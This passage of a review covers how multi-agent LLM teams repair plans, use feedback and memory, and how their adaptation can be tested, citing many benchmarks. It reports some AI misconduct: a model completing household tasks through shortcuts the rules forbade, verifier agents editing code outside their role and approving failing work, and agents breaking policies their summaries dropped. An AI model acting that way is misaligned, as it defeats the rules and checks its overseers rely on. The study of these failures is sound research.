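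If a result Dittany had accepted turns out to be invalid, it also arranges a new one and reassesses the finished work that used the old one. In the shop, it could then reopen the database query while keeping the date filter, if one of its checks caught the wrong prices.

Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 9,000 tasks across 30 existing multi-agent applications, all running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some token counts are estimates.

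| Version | Tasks done correctly (%) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0 | 318 |
| Repairs to single actions only | 52.5 | 326 |
| Repairs to the wider plan only | 69.2 | 451 |
| Both | 84.8 | 375 |

Repairing only single actions gave worse results than making no repairs. False alarms may be part of the reason, since about 12 per cent of the failures the full system reported were not real. Even the full system failed 431 tasks that the applications had done correctly without it. Combining the two kinds of repair used fewer tokens than revising the wider plan every time, presumably because many problems needed only a small correction.

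Starting over was less effective. Reflexion, which retries the task with written notes on what went wrong, got 63.5 per cent right and used 495 million tokens.

Dittany helps most in applications that originally did poorly. Almost nine tenths of the overall gain comes from ten applications that originally got at most a third of their tasks right. For example, nearly all the failed reports in a stock analysis application lacked a required figure for how much the price fluctuates, and Dittany calculated it from prices the agents already had.

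Sun and colleagues didn't change the agents' environment during a run, and the failures came from the agents' ordinary work. The results therefore show that a team's partly finished work can be worth repairing, but they don't show that Dittany would detect a change in the database.

### When the surroundings change under a team

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It simulates a smartphone with apps such as email, shopping and calendars, where time passes and events happen while the agent works. For example, a friend may reply to suggest a different time for a viewing, and the agent then has to update the calendar.

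One set of tasks adds tool errors and irrelevant events. Another replaces apps with agents, so the main agent has to ask a calendar agent to make the change. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, for some of the 2025 models that Froger and colleagues tested.

| Model | Long sequences of actions | Changing events | Tool errors and distractions | Working through other agents |
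|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 69 | 40 | 35 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (with reasoning) | 62 | 42 | 31 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 | 34 | 24 | 19 | 18 |

The columns use different tasks, so the gaps between them don't measure only the effect of change. Only the last column involves more than one agent, and it gives a single score for each model, so it doesn't show how much worse these groups do when events change. The groups are also a limited kind of team, in which the main agent calls an app's agent for a particular job and gets a report back. *ARE* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, describes these other agents as part of the environment and not as equal partners.

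The score depended on both the model used as the main agent and the model used for the apps. When Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, filled both roles, the score was 8.5 per cent. Using Claude Sonnet 4 in one role raised it to between 16 and 18 per cent, and using it in both raised it to 29 per cent.

Gaia2 also shows that careful thought can make an agent act too late. GPT-5 at high effort completed none of the tasks with tight timing, but it completed 34 per cent when Froger and colleagues paused the clock while it was thinking. A team that discusses a change before acting on it would lose even more time.

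*DynaHMRC* (2026) offers a more direct test by changing the task while a team of LLM-controlled robots is working on it. Ingredients change, areas become off limits, and robots join or leave. CoELA, an earlier system of cooperating LLM agents, did much worse when the team suddenly shrank. In a sandwich-making task, the base ingredient changes after the robots have started stacking. The more layers they have added by then, the more they have to remove before they can replace the bottom one.

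## What feedback and memory add

After a team repairs its plan, it needs to check whether the repair worked and remember what it learned. Feedback during a task, such as a failed test, lets the team find and correct an error before finishing the work, but it often doesn't show which agent should make the correction.

An agent can also remember how a teammate has behaved in the current episode (one run of the task). Goel and colleagues' cooking agent, BayesBeliefAgent, does this by counting the skills its partner has completed. Such a memory helps the agent interpret the partner's next moves, but old observations become misleading if the partner changes.

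A team can also carry lessons from one episode to the next. In the online shop, a note that the database stores prices in cents would have stopped the refunds team from listing the $20 book at $2,000. But if the engineers later switched back to dollars, the same note would lead a team to list the book at 20 cents.

### When everyone corrects the same error

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies groups that get feedback but can't talk. In its game, Group Binary Search, 2 to 17 players each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Everyone gets the same feedback on the total, but nobody sees anyone else's number.

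Suppose three players have a target of 60 and each starts with 25. They learn that their total is 15 too high, so each subtracts 15.

| Round | Each player's number | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | Too high by 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | Too low by 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | Too high by 60 |

Each player's correction would be right if the other two kept their numbers. Because all three make it, the group corrects the error three times over. If n players each correct a fraction f of the error, then

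new error = (1 − n × f) × old error

With three players and f = 1, the error doubles and changes sign every round. The group could have won in round 2 if each player had subtracted 5, or if one player had subtracted 15 and the others had changed nothing, but the players have no way to agree on either. The shop's team made the same mistake when two workers each converted the price from cents.

Maini and colleagues compared LLM groups with 18 groups of people from an earlier experiment, using the same group sizes and targets. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds. Players learned whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learned by how much. The table gives the average number of rounds a group needed, first with the direction alone and then with the exact error, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds. The models reasoned in writing before answering.

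| Players | Groups of 2–3 | Groups of 4–7 | Groups of 10–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3 / 4.3 | 10.8 / 8.7 | 12.9 / 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.7 / 5.0 | 10.5 / 8.4 | 12.6 / 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.7 / 5.4 | 7.6 / 8.1 | 13.7 / 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1 / 9.0 | 11.6 / 13.7 | 14.6 / 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.2 / 10.3 | 10.0 / 14.6 | 14.1 / 14.8 |

In the smallest groups, all four models beat people when the feedback gave only a direction. Knowing the exact error halved the number of rounds that small groups of people needed, but it helped the DeepSeek models much less and made Gemini and Llama slower at every group size. One likely reason is that players who know the exact error are each tempted to correct all of it.

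The groups' reactions support this. A group that corrects its total perfectly has a reaction slope of −1, because it lowers the total by exactly the amount it was too high. People averaged −0.77, so they corrected about three quarters of the error. The LLM groups averaged −1.39, so they overcorrected by 39 per cent.

An overshoot of 39 per cent would not by itself keep a group from the target, because the error would still shrink every round. The average combines two different problems. Small groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents that didn't reason in writing finished only about 1 away from the target when they failed with exact feedback. Two players whose total is 1 short can each add 1, find the total 1 over, each subtract 1, and repeat this until the game ends. Large groups of Llama agents, by contrast, finished 129 away on average when they failed.

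In games with exact feedback, some people also kept the same number for the whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. They made up 4 per cent of players in small groups, 12 per cent in medium groups and 19 per cent in large ones. No LLM player did this, and most kept switching even when the total was close to the target.

Simple remedies didn't help much. Maini and colleagues told small groups of agents to develop distinct roles, for instance by reacting less if the others were reacting too much. This slowed the groups in five of six comparisons, although the prompt also revealed the total. Mixing three models in one group made the agents behave less alike, but with exact feedback the mixed groups solved only 14 per cent of the small games and none of the larger ones.

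Training did change how often the model switched numbers. Maini and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, for giving a sensible reason to keep its number. During training, it went from almost never keeping its number to almost always keeping it. Versions from partway through training often solved the most games, as one would expect, since a group can't correct anything if nobody switches.

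The agents also learned little from one game to the next. People needed about 0.6 fewer rounds with each successive game when feedback was exact, and about 0.9 fewer when it was directional. Most of the LLM groups took about as many rounds in later games as in earlier ones, and Gemini's groups needed 0.9 more rounds with each game when they reasoned in writing. Each agent's prompt included its own guesses and the feedback from all earlier games, but the researchers removed its earlier written reasoning to save space. That may have made learning harder, but agents that never reasoned in writing didn't clearly improve either.

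These models are old, and newer ones might do better. Agents in most teams can also talk to each other, so they can assign the correction to one member. The experiment is therefore best read as a warning against telling the whole team about an error without saying who should fix it.

### Sharing lessons during a task

A team whose agents can talk to each other can learn to divide the work better. *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes LIET, a system for agents that do simulated household chores together, such as putting away groceries.

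Each agent first learns how long actions take. Walking to another room may take many steps, while putting down a plate takes few. Before the team starts work, agents explore the house and record the cost of each action. A small LLM then learns to predict these costs by minimizing the average of

(actual steps − predicted steps)²

During the task, the agent's main model sees the predicted cost of each option before it chooses one.

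The agents also keep a shared list of tips for writing useful messages, with a limit of 100 words. When Alice sends Bob a message, Bob can consider whether it helped him plan and then revise the list. Both agents use the new version for their next messages. In one episode, the list included advice to assign tasks clearly and be flexible about who did what. Alice first proposed dividing the house by room, and by the end they were dividing the work object by object.

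With GPT-4o as the main model, pairs of agents needed the following numbers of steps to finish their chores:

| Version of LIET | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Full system | 40.3 |
| No revision of the shared list | 49.3 |
| No learned action costs | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o estimates the costs itself | 57.6 |

Both parts seem to help, and asking GPT-4o to guess the costs was worse than giving it none. However, each average covers only ten episodes. The version without revision also used a fixed message prompt instead of a fixed list of good tips, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of revising the list from the benefit of having one. LIET's advantage over other systems nearly vanished when the agents had to work from camera images, where it needed 85.0 steps and ProAgent needed 86.2.

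LIET's list improves how the agents communicate, but it doesn't record whether a particular teammate is doing well. None of the tests included a teammate that got worse or changed strategy.

### Recognizing a type of teammate

*RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses examples from earlier episodes to identify an unfamiliar partner's type. Its agent plays Overcooked with one of five types of partner, such as one that concentrates on filling pots or one that keeps fetching plates. For the first 20 of an episode's 400 steps, the agent follows a default strategy while watching the partner.

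A program then turns the partner's behaviour into a short description, including how long it stood near the plates and how often it used the pots. The program retrieves the five most similar descriptions from a labelled collection, and GPT-5 compares them with the new one to identify the partner's type. For the rest of the episode, the agent follows a strategy already trained for that type with reinforcement learning.

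The table gives the share of partners each method classified correctly, followed by the average reward. The "ordinary classifier" is logistic regression, a simple statistical method, applied to the same measurements of behaviour.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCollab | 92% / 121 | 77% / 182 | 96% / 146 |
| ReCollab without examples | 66% / 103 | 39% / 150 | 35% / 66 |
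| Ordinary classifier | 96% / 130 | 69% / 201 | 81% / 140 |
| Default strategy throughout | – / 46 | – / 190 | – / 44 |
| Told the type at the start | – / 188 | – / 272 | – / 188 |

The retrieved examples clearly helped GPT-5 recognize partners. But in Asymmetric Advantage, where each player has easier access to different equipment, ReCollab scored lower than the ordinary classifier even though it classified more partners correctly. It also scored slightly lower than an agent that never adapted. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that better recognition brought no visible gain there. Some mistakes probably matter more than others, since confusing two types of partner that call for similar strategies barely lowers the score.

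Waiting too long for more evidence also hurts performance. In Coordination Ring, classifications were close to random after five steps of observation, and 20 steps gave the best accuracy and reward. Observing for longer reduced the reward because the pair settled into a poor way of working that could be hard to change.

ReCollab chooses a strategy to suit a new teammate, but it chooses only once. This prevents it from switching back and forth, but also from adapting if the teammate changes later. If the teammate changed at step 100, the agent would spend the remaining 300 steps with the wrong strategy.

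### Five episodes with the same partner

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a much newer model learns about a partner by working with it repeatedly. The study ran ProAgent with GPT-6.1 Sol in a version of Overcooked where two players stand on opposite sides of a counter. Every recipe needs one ingredient from each side, so the players must settle on the same recipe without talking. Each round had five episodes with the same partner, and the LLM received a summary of every earlier episode in the round, including who picked up what and whether the pair succeeded.

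With fixed partners, which always made the same recipe, the agent succeeded every time. With adaptive partners that could make every recipe, it succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes. It could pick a recipe and let its partner follow. Its success rate with these partners rose from 87 per cent in the first episode to 92 per cent in the fifth, but that rise could easily be chance.

The harder test had six recipes in three pairs, and each adaptive partner could make only one pair. The agent's success rate fell to 33 per cent overall, though it rose from 16 per cent in the first episode to 46 per cent in the fifth. Memory between episodes clearly helped, but less than it could have, because an agent that tried a new pair after every failure would reach the right one by the third episode at the latest.

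Watching the partner may have revealed little, because these partners had learned to wait. In 94 per cent of episodes in a separate analysis, they settled on a recipe after a fixed teammate did. An agent that Biswas and colleagues trained on such partners succeeded 77 per cent of the time by picking up one ingredient to test whether the partner would fetch the matching one. This agent had practised in the game and GPT-6.1 Sol had not, so the comparison isn't equal. But it suggests that when a lead is unsure what a worker can do, it is useful to give the worker a small task before relying on it for a large one.

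### When memory misleads

A team's assessment of a member can go out of date. In MeshHeal, old scores delayed recovered agents' return to ordinary work.

Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, tested old judgements more directly. Six copies of a model answered questions together. Each had one passage of text, and only two of the passages contained the evidence. In each of three rounds, an agent could read one teammate's answer from the previous round and revise its own. A program chose the teammate using a record of how useful each one had been.

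After 40 questions, some teams kept this record for the next 40 and others started afresh. While the same two agents kept getting the evidence, the record raised the share of choices to consult another agent with evidence by 4 to 5 percentage points in two models. The accuracy of the final answers didn't detectably change. Consulting a better-informed teammate helps only if that teammate's answer is right and the agent reading it uses it well.

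Chu and colleagues then gave the evidence to two different agents, using a third model. Teams with the old record scored 1.5 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than teams that started afresh. This is weak evidence of harm, because the researchers' planned comparison, which subtracts the record's effect when nothing moved, gave −1.4 points with a 95 per cent interval from −3.5 to 0.7. The program also scored every revised answer against the correct one, so it could update the old record quickly. Few real teams get such feedback, so an outdated judgement could last longer in them.

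An agent can also copy its own early mistakes. At the start of its tenth two-player game of Group Binary Search, a DeepSeek-V3.1 agent noted that it had opened all nine earlier games with 25. It worked out that about 38 would be a better guess, then chose 25 again "for consistency". If its partner also opened with 25, their total would be 50, below the minimum target of 51 given in the prompt.

Written memories can preserve errors in the same way. In a run from *KEEPER* (2026), a single agent's memory held a false claim about what was in a metal pot. The claim remained through several updates even though the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The memory also listed the wrong room as the agent's location, and this error came back after an update had corrected it.

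That is only one selected run, but *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports an experiment on the effects of such an error. An agent had written in its notes that it had to build towers by throwing blocks instead of placing them. When the researchers erased this belief, the agent built taller towers. Different agents recorded different false beliefs, so sharing notes might help a team find them. It might also spread them, since a bad tip on a list like LIET's would reach every agent, but LIET's experiments didn't test this.

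Summaries create another risk on long tasks. When an agent has nearly filled its context window, the amount of text its model can read at once, the software usually prompts the model for a summary and continues from the summary alone. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave single agents programming tasks with three rules, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, although the software had prompted the models to keep any constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5.

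Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions in which people gave instructions along the way. The summaries lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it was building by reading its own files, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

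Neither test measured what happens to a constraint that changes midway. Such a constraint seems likely to be at greater risk, because the files may still contain the old version. Suppose the page worker's summary leaves out the message that prices now arrive in cents. The worker would reread its half-finished spending chart, see that it was written for dollars, and keep building it that way.

A summary can also make an old plan look like an established fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent reading a summary can't tell which entries came from its surroundings and which the summarizing model made up as next steps. The paper proposes comparing each entry with the original history and deleting those the history doesn't support. An outdated constraint might still pass this check, though, because the early part of the history would support it.

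It may be safer to keep the current constraints outside the summary, in a list that the lead updates and the software adds to every agent's prompt. Some evidence suggests this would work for a single agent. In *Governance Decay* (2026), one model broke a policy 60 per cent of the time when its summary left the policy out, and never when the researchers put the policy back into the same summary.

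## How to test whether a team can adapt

A team can finish its work despite a fault without adapting to it, as the debating teams with a spare answer did. To tell the difference, testers have to run the same job under several conditions.

Suppose the online shop wants to know how its team would cope if the database worker became worse at coding halfway through building the order page.

### Setting up the test

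The shop should first check that the database worker writes good code when healthy and bad code when degraded. It should degrade the worker by switching it to a weaker model, since telling a capable model that it is bad at databases hardly changes what it can do. At least one teammate must also be able to take over the database work, or the team will have nobody to reassign it to.

This check needs its own runs, because if the shop picks jobs that the team did well on once, some of that success will have been luck, and the next runs will look worse even without a fault. The same problem may affect a result in *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which compared three-agent teams with single agents on 155 tasks. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the 20% of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, and about 7 to 10 points lower on the 60% where it scored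 highest. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a single agent struggles. But a single agent that did badly partly through bad luck would probably have improved on a second try without a team.

Next, the shop runs the team on the same job many times without a fault. Results can differ between runs, so the shop needs to know the normal range as well as the average.

Once the database worker has finished half of its functions, the software introduces the fault by switching the worker to the weaker model for the rest of the run, without telling any of the agents. By then the other agents have reason to trust the worker, and part of the page depends on its code. Because the switch depends on progress instead of elapsed time, fast and slow teams meet the fault at the same stage. Enough work must also remain for the team to respond. MeshHeal took 8 to 12 tasks on average to isolate a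 failing agent, so a fault that starts three subtasks from the end would test very little.

A test must also make recovery possible. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) put five kinds of fault into a chain of calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always recovered from a broken tool by doing the calculation itself, but it never recovered from three of the other faults. This was partly because a corrupted value in this chain always makes the final answer wrong, and a retry runs into the same fault. A score of zero on such a test may therefore reflect the test's design more than the agents' ability to adapt.

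If the faults are random, every team should face the same ones. An ordinary random number generator returns numbers in the order of the calls, so a team that sends one extra message could get different faults. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) avoids this by tying each random draw to a fixed key.

The shop also needs a false-alarm condition, in which minor irregularities occur but there is no lasting problem. The database worker might get one price wrong, answer slowly once, or switch to an equally good method. A sensible team corrects the price and keeps the worker. Without this condition, the most suspicious team would look best, even though extra vigilance cut healthy teams' output by more than a third in the kitchen experiment.

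Two further conditions help to explain the results. In one, the fault occurs but the team may not change its plan. *Drift-Bench* (2026) makes a similar comparison for single agents, giving them faulty instructions and either allowing or forbidding clarifying questions. The shop should forbid only the kind of change being studied. Mieczkowski and colleagues' frozen task graphs blocked both new tasks and reassignment.

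In the other, the software tells the lead which worker has become worse, in what way, and that the problem will last. This team doesn't need to notice or diagnose the problem, so its result shows how well it responds. Leaving such information in a test by accident can make the results misleading. One repair method in OrchestraBench appeared to stop errors from spreading, but most of its benefit came from a signal that told it which results it could trust.

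Here are some invented success rates for the shop's team:

| Condition | Success | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 90% | – |
| Hiccups only | 86% | Against no fault: the cost of hiccups and of overreacting to them |
| Fault, may not replan | 40% | Against no fault: the damage if the plan stays fixed |
| Fault, may replan | 60% | Against the team that may not replan: the benefit of changing the plan |
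| Fault, told about it | 80% | Against the team that isn't told: the cost of noticing late or misdiagnosing |

The fault lowers the score of a team with a fixed plan by 50 points, and replanning recovers 20 of them. Of the remaining 30, 20 are lost because the team doesn't notice or understand the problem in time. The other 10 are lost even when the lead knows everything, either because the team responds badly or because nobody could have undone the damage.

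### What to measure

A test should report six measures together:

- **Time to detection** is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first message or action that responds to it.
- **Correct diagnosis** is the share of faulty runs in which the team correctly states what has gone wrong. The testers can check this, because they created the fault.
- **Recovery** is the share of the lost performance that the team regains.
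- **False alarms** are the share of runs without a lasting fault in which the team blames or replaces a healthy agent. An alarm raised before the fault begins is also false.
- **Replans** are the number of times the team changes its plan.
- **Cost** is the tokens and time for the whole run, including any monitoring.

Recovery can be written as

recovery = (S_replan − S_fixed) / (S_healthy − S_fixed)

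where S_replan is the score of the team that may replan, S_fixed the score of the team that may not, and S_healthy the score without a fault. The shop's team gets (60 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 40 per cent. Kim and colleagues use a formula of the same form to measure how much a team regains when the agent writing the code can't read the full requirements. They leave out tasks where the bottom of the fraction is 0.05 or less, because dividing by a tiny number produces wild results. The shop should do the same with faults that barely matter.

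Average detection times can be misleading if some teams never detect the fault. A team that caught one fault in ten immediately and missed the rest would appear faster than a team that caught all ten within a few minutes. It is better to report the share of faults detected alongside the median detection time, counting each missed fault as if it were detected after the run ended. A detection may also not show up in messages, as Heo and colleagues acknowledge, since an agent may start working around a teammate without saying so.

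Detection and recovery need separate scores because teams often detect a fault without recovering from it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The agents detected the fault in a third of them but never went on to remove the error it had caused. Detection therefore isn't enough, but the study can't show how often it leads to recovery, because a team that detected a fault and recovered would not be in a sample of failed runs.

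Testers also have to let the run continue after the fault. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), single agents recovered from 3 to 26 per cent of malformed tool calls, for example by noticing that nothing had changed and issuing a corrected call. A test that stopped at the malformed call would have counted these recoveries as failures.

Two teams can reach the same final score in very different ways. In a hypothetical example, Team A assigns each subtask to one agent and reassigns it when something goes wrong, while Team B gives every subtask to three agents and takes a vote.

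| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the fault | 70% | 70% |
| Success without the fault | 90% | 72% |
| Success with the fault, no replanning allowed | 40% | 69% |
| Faults detected | 85% | 10% |
| Median time to detection | 6 steps | Not detected |
| Correct diagnosis | 65% | 5% |
| False alarms | 12% | 2% |
| Replans per run | 3 | 0.2 |
| Tokens per run | 150,000 | 400,000 |

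Team A adapted and regained 60 per cent of the performance it would otherwise have lost to the fault. The fault hardly affected Team B, because two healthy agents outvoted the bad one. Team B's recovery is 33 per cent, but that is one point out of three, which is too small a difference to mean anything. The shop might still prefer Team B for a short job where a false alarm would be damaging, but voting won't help if the database changes.

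Real results show similar differences. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) gave a main agent 1,000 decisions that depended on facts only its teammates had. Each decision came in four versions, one with reliable teammates and three in which a teammate failed at first. The teammate might answer about the wrong month, leave out a detail or not reply at all, but it gave the right information if the main agent followed up properly.

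| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reliable colleagues | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy when an answer is about the wrong thing | 45.8% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy when a colleague doesn't reply at first | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Rounds of conversation when a colleague doesn't reply at first | 5.0 | 3.2 |

The two models looked equally good with reliable colleagues, but Sol accepted far more answers about the wrong thing. In more than half of those runs, it never asked a corrective question. When a colleague failed to reply, the two were about equally accurate, but Sol needed more rounds. The test measures only the main agent, so it can't show whether a whole team would have caught the answers about the wrong thing.

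### How many runs to do

Suppose the shop wants to confirm that a team told about the fault really does recover more often than one that isn't, with true rates of 80 and 60 per cent. The usual standard allows a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and requires an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one. The number of runs needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

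where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk (counting differences in either direction) and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. With 0.8 and 0.6 this gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 79 runs per condition. All five of the shop's conditions would take 395 runs. Smaller differences need many more, and telling 80 per cent from 70 would take about 290 runs per condition.

Few studies do this many. With ten runs and a true success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is

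√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points. About a third of the time, such a team would score 30 per cent or less, or 70 per cent or more. Mieczkowski and colleagues ran ten trials for each combination of team structure, model and task, so their pooled results are much more reliable than the result for any one combination. Thirty runs are better but still rough. In OrchestraBench, a recovery rate of 30 per cent from 30 runs had a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 47.

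A single run can be useless for comparing settings. Silva and Macharet (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*, had small open models rescue victims in a simulated building, and ran each set-up once per model at each of two levels of randomness. On one map, the agents using Qwen2.5 14B failed at the lower level and succeeded at the higher one, while on another map they did the reverse. The maps could have caused this difference, but chance would explain it just as well.

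The runs should also cover many different jobs, because 79 runs of the order page show only how the team handles that page. When Kim and colleagues changed details such as where the bugs were, 29 per cent of the results for the same team on the same task flipped between pass and fail. Using the same jobs in every condition helps, so that no condition gets easier ones.

Comparing two teams' recovery means estimating how much each team gains from replanning. This involves four success rates instead of the two needed for one team, so detecting a difference of the same size takes roughly twice as many runs per condition.

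### What current benchmarks measure

Several recent benchmarks measure coordination more closely than a final score does. These are the best results by a language model on three of them:

| Benchmark | Best model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ALEM, hardest setting | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5% of the coordination reward, 13.8% of the basic reward |
| CoCoBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.8% success, coordination score 0.90 |
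| TeamBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.8% as a team, 35.6% alone |

None of them has published results for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5, which might do better.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) describes ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, build and fight. ALEM scores basic tasks separately from those that need several agents, such as striking the same target at the same moment. In the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned the second-highest basic reward, 11.8 per cent of the possible total, but only 4.2 per cent of the coordination reward. Removing the agents' messages cut Gemini's coordination reward from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent, but its basic reward only from 13.8 to 11.6 per cent.

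Results from ALEM also suggest that replacing a failing agent with a different model could hurt coordination. Tessera and colleagues tried six mixed teams, and all of them coordinated worse than the average for the same models in teams of identical copies. Coordination fell by a mean of 3.3 points, although basic reward rose by 1.1. Coordination also varied with the roles each model played. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models got 5.0 per cent of the coordination reward with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 per cent with all three roles rotated. Most of these teams played only ten games, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a test in which every agent uses the same model could make substitution look easier than it would be in practice.

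Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, test four kinds of coordination in 897 simulated household tasks. Agents must divide up work, do things in the right order, share a single tool, or hand objects over by way of a table. Each kind has its own score. For handovers it is

score = 1 − min(1, (overflows + waits) / handovers)

An overflow happens when one agent puts down objects faster than the next can collect them, and a wait happens when the next agent finds the table empty. Ten handovers with two overflows and one wait would score 0.7.

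These scores can show bad teamwork behind a good result. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63 per cent of the tasks but followed the rules in only 47 per cent, so it completed some tasks by taking a shortcut that the rules forbade. The top scores are weaker evidence of teamwork, because a single model saw everything and chose every agent's actions. In a smaller comparison of four models, that arrangement succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for separate agents that could talk to each other and 37 per cent for separate agents that couldn't.

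Across all 11 models in CoCoBench, the success rate fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 45.8 with three and 43.1 with four, though it hardly fell for the strongest models. The drop was much steeper for coding agents in *CooperBench* (2026), from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 30.0 with four, though on only 46 tasks. Results with two agents may be a poor guide to how four will perform, so the shop should test the team size it plans to use.

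TeamBench addresses a different problem: agents may ignore their roles. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor writes the code from a short brief, and a verifier approves or rejects the result. The operating system stops each agent from doing the others' jobs. When Kim and colleagues assigned the same roles only by prompt, the pass rate did not differ significantly, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 when the operating system enforced the roles.

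A verifier that takes over from a failing executor is cheating in a test of fixed roles, but it might be doing the right thing in a test of adaptation. The shop should therefore let its agents change roles, which TeamBench doesn't allow, and record who did what. It also shouldn't rely on the team to judge whether it has recovered. When TeamBench's verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49 per cent of the time.

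An agent can also take over a teammate's job only if it is able to do that job. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a two-player version of the kitchen game, gives the players different actions, so neither can finish alone. An extended evaluation, *Beyond Task Success*, adds kitchens in which either player can do everything. These are better for testing adaptation because one player can make up for the other's failure. *Beyond Task Success* found that teams with high success rates often repeated work and answered requests late or not at all.

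### When the disruption begins

None of these four benchmarks makes a teammate that was working well perform worse partway through a task. Other studies do disrupt the team, but they start the disruption at different points, which limits what each can show.

| Study | What changes | When it begins | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues' kitchen | One player works against the plan | At the start of the episode | Noticing that a good teammate has become worse |
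| MeshHeal | Two agents switch to a weaker model | Between tasks | Rescuing a half-finished task |
| Goel and colleagues' kitchen | A competent partner moves to another activity | Repeatedly during the episode | Responding to a partner that does poor work |
| *Beyond Perfect Teammates* | A colleague's first response is wrong, incomplete or missing | At the first request | Dealing with a problem that lasts |

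A fault that is present from the start could be harder to notice, because the team has never seen the faulty agent work properly, or easier, because the other agents have not yet learned to rely on that agent. There is also no earlier, fault-free period in which the team could raise a false alarm, so testers can't tell whether the team noticed the fault or would have suspected that agent anyway.

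When the change comes between tasks, the team starts the next task with no unfinished work to sort out. If the database worker in the shop example faltered mid-task, it would leave a mixture of good and bad code, and its replacement would have to work out which was which. A competent partner that switches to a different activity also interrupts work in progress, but its teammates should adjust to the switch rather than check or replace the partner.

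There appears to be no published experiment in which a teammate's work gets worse partway through a shared task and stays worse. Heo and colleagues say they could not observe such a decline in their own study. The robot experiments in DynaHMRC come fairly close, since robots leave the team mid-job, but a robot's absence is much easier to notice than a decline in the quality of its work.

Researchers could adapt existing setups for such an experiment. They could switch to a weaker model, as MeshHeal does, but in the middle of a long coding project instead of between tasks. ALEM would need only a small change. In its hardest setting, a specialist always succeeds at its own kind of work, while other agents succeed at it 10 per cent of the time. Making the miner a non-specialist halfway through the game would cause a lasting decline that starts at a known point, and either of the other two agents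 could respond to it.
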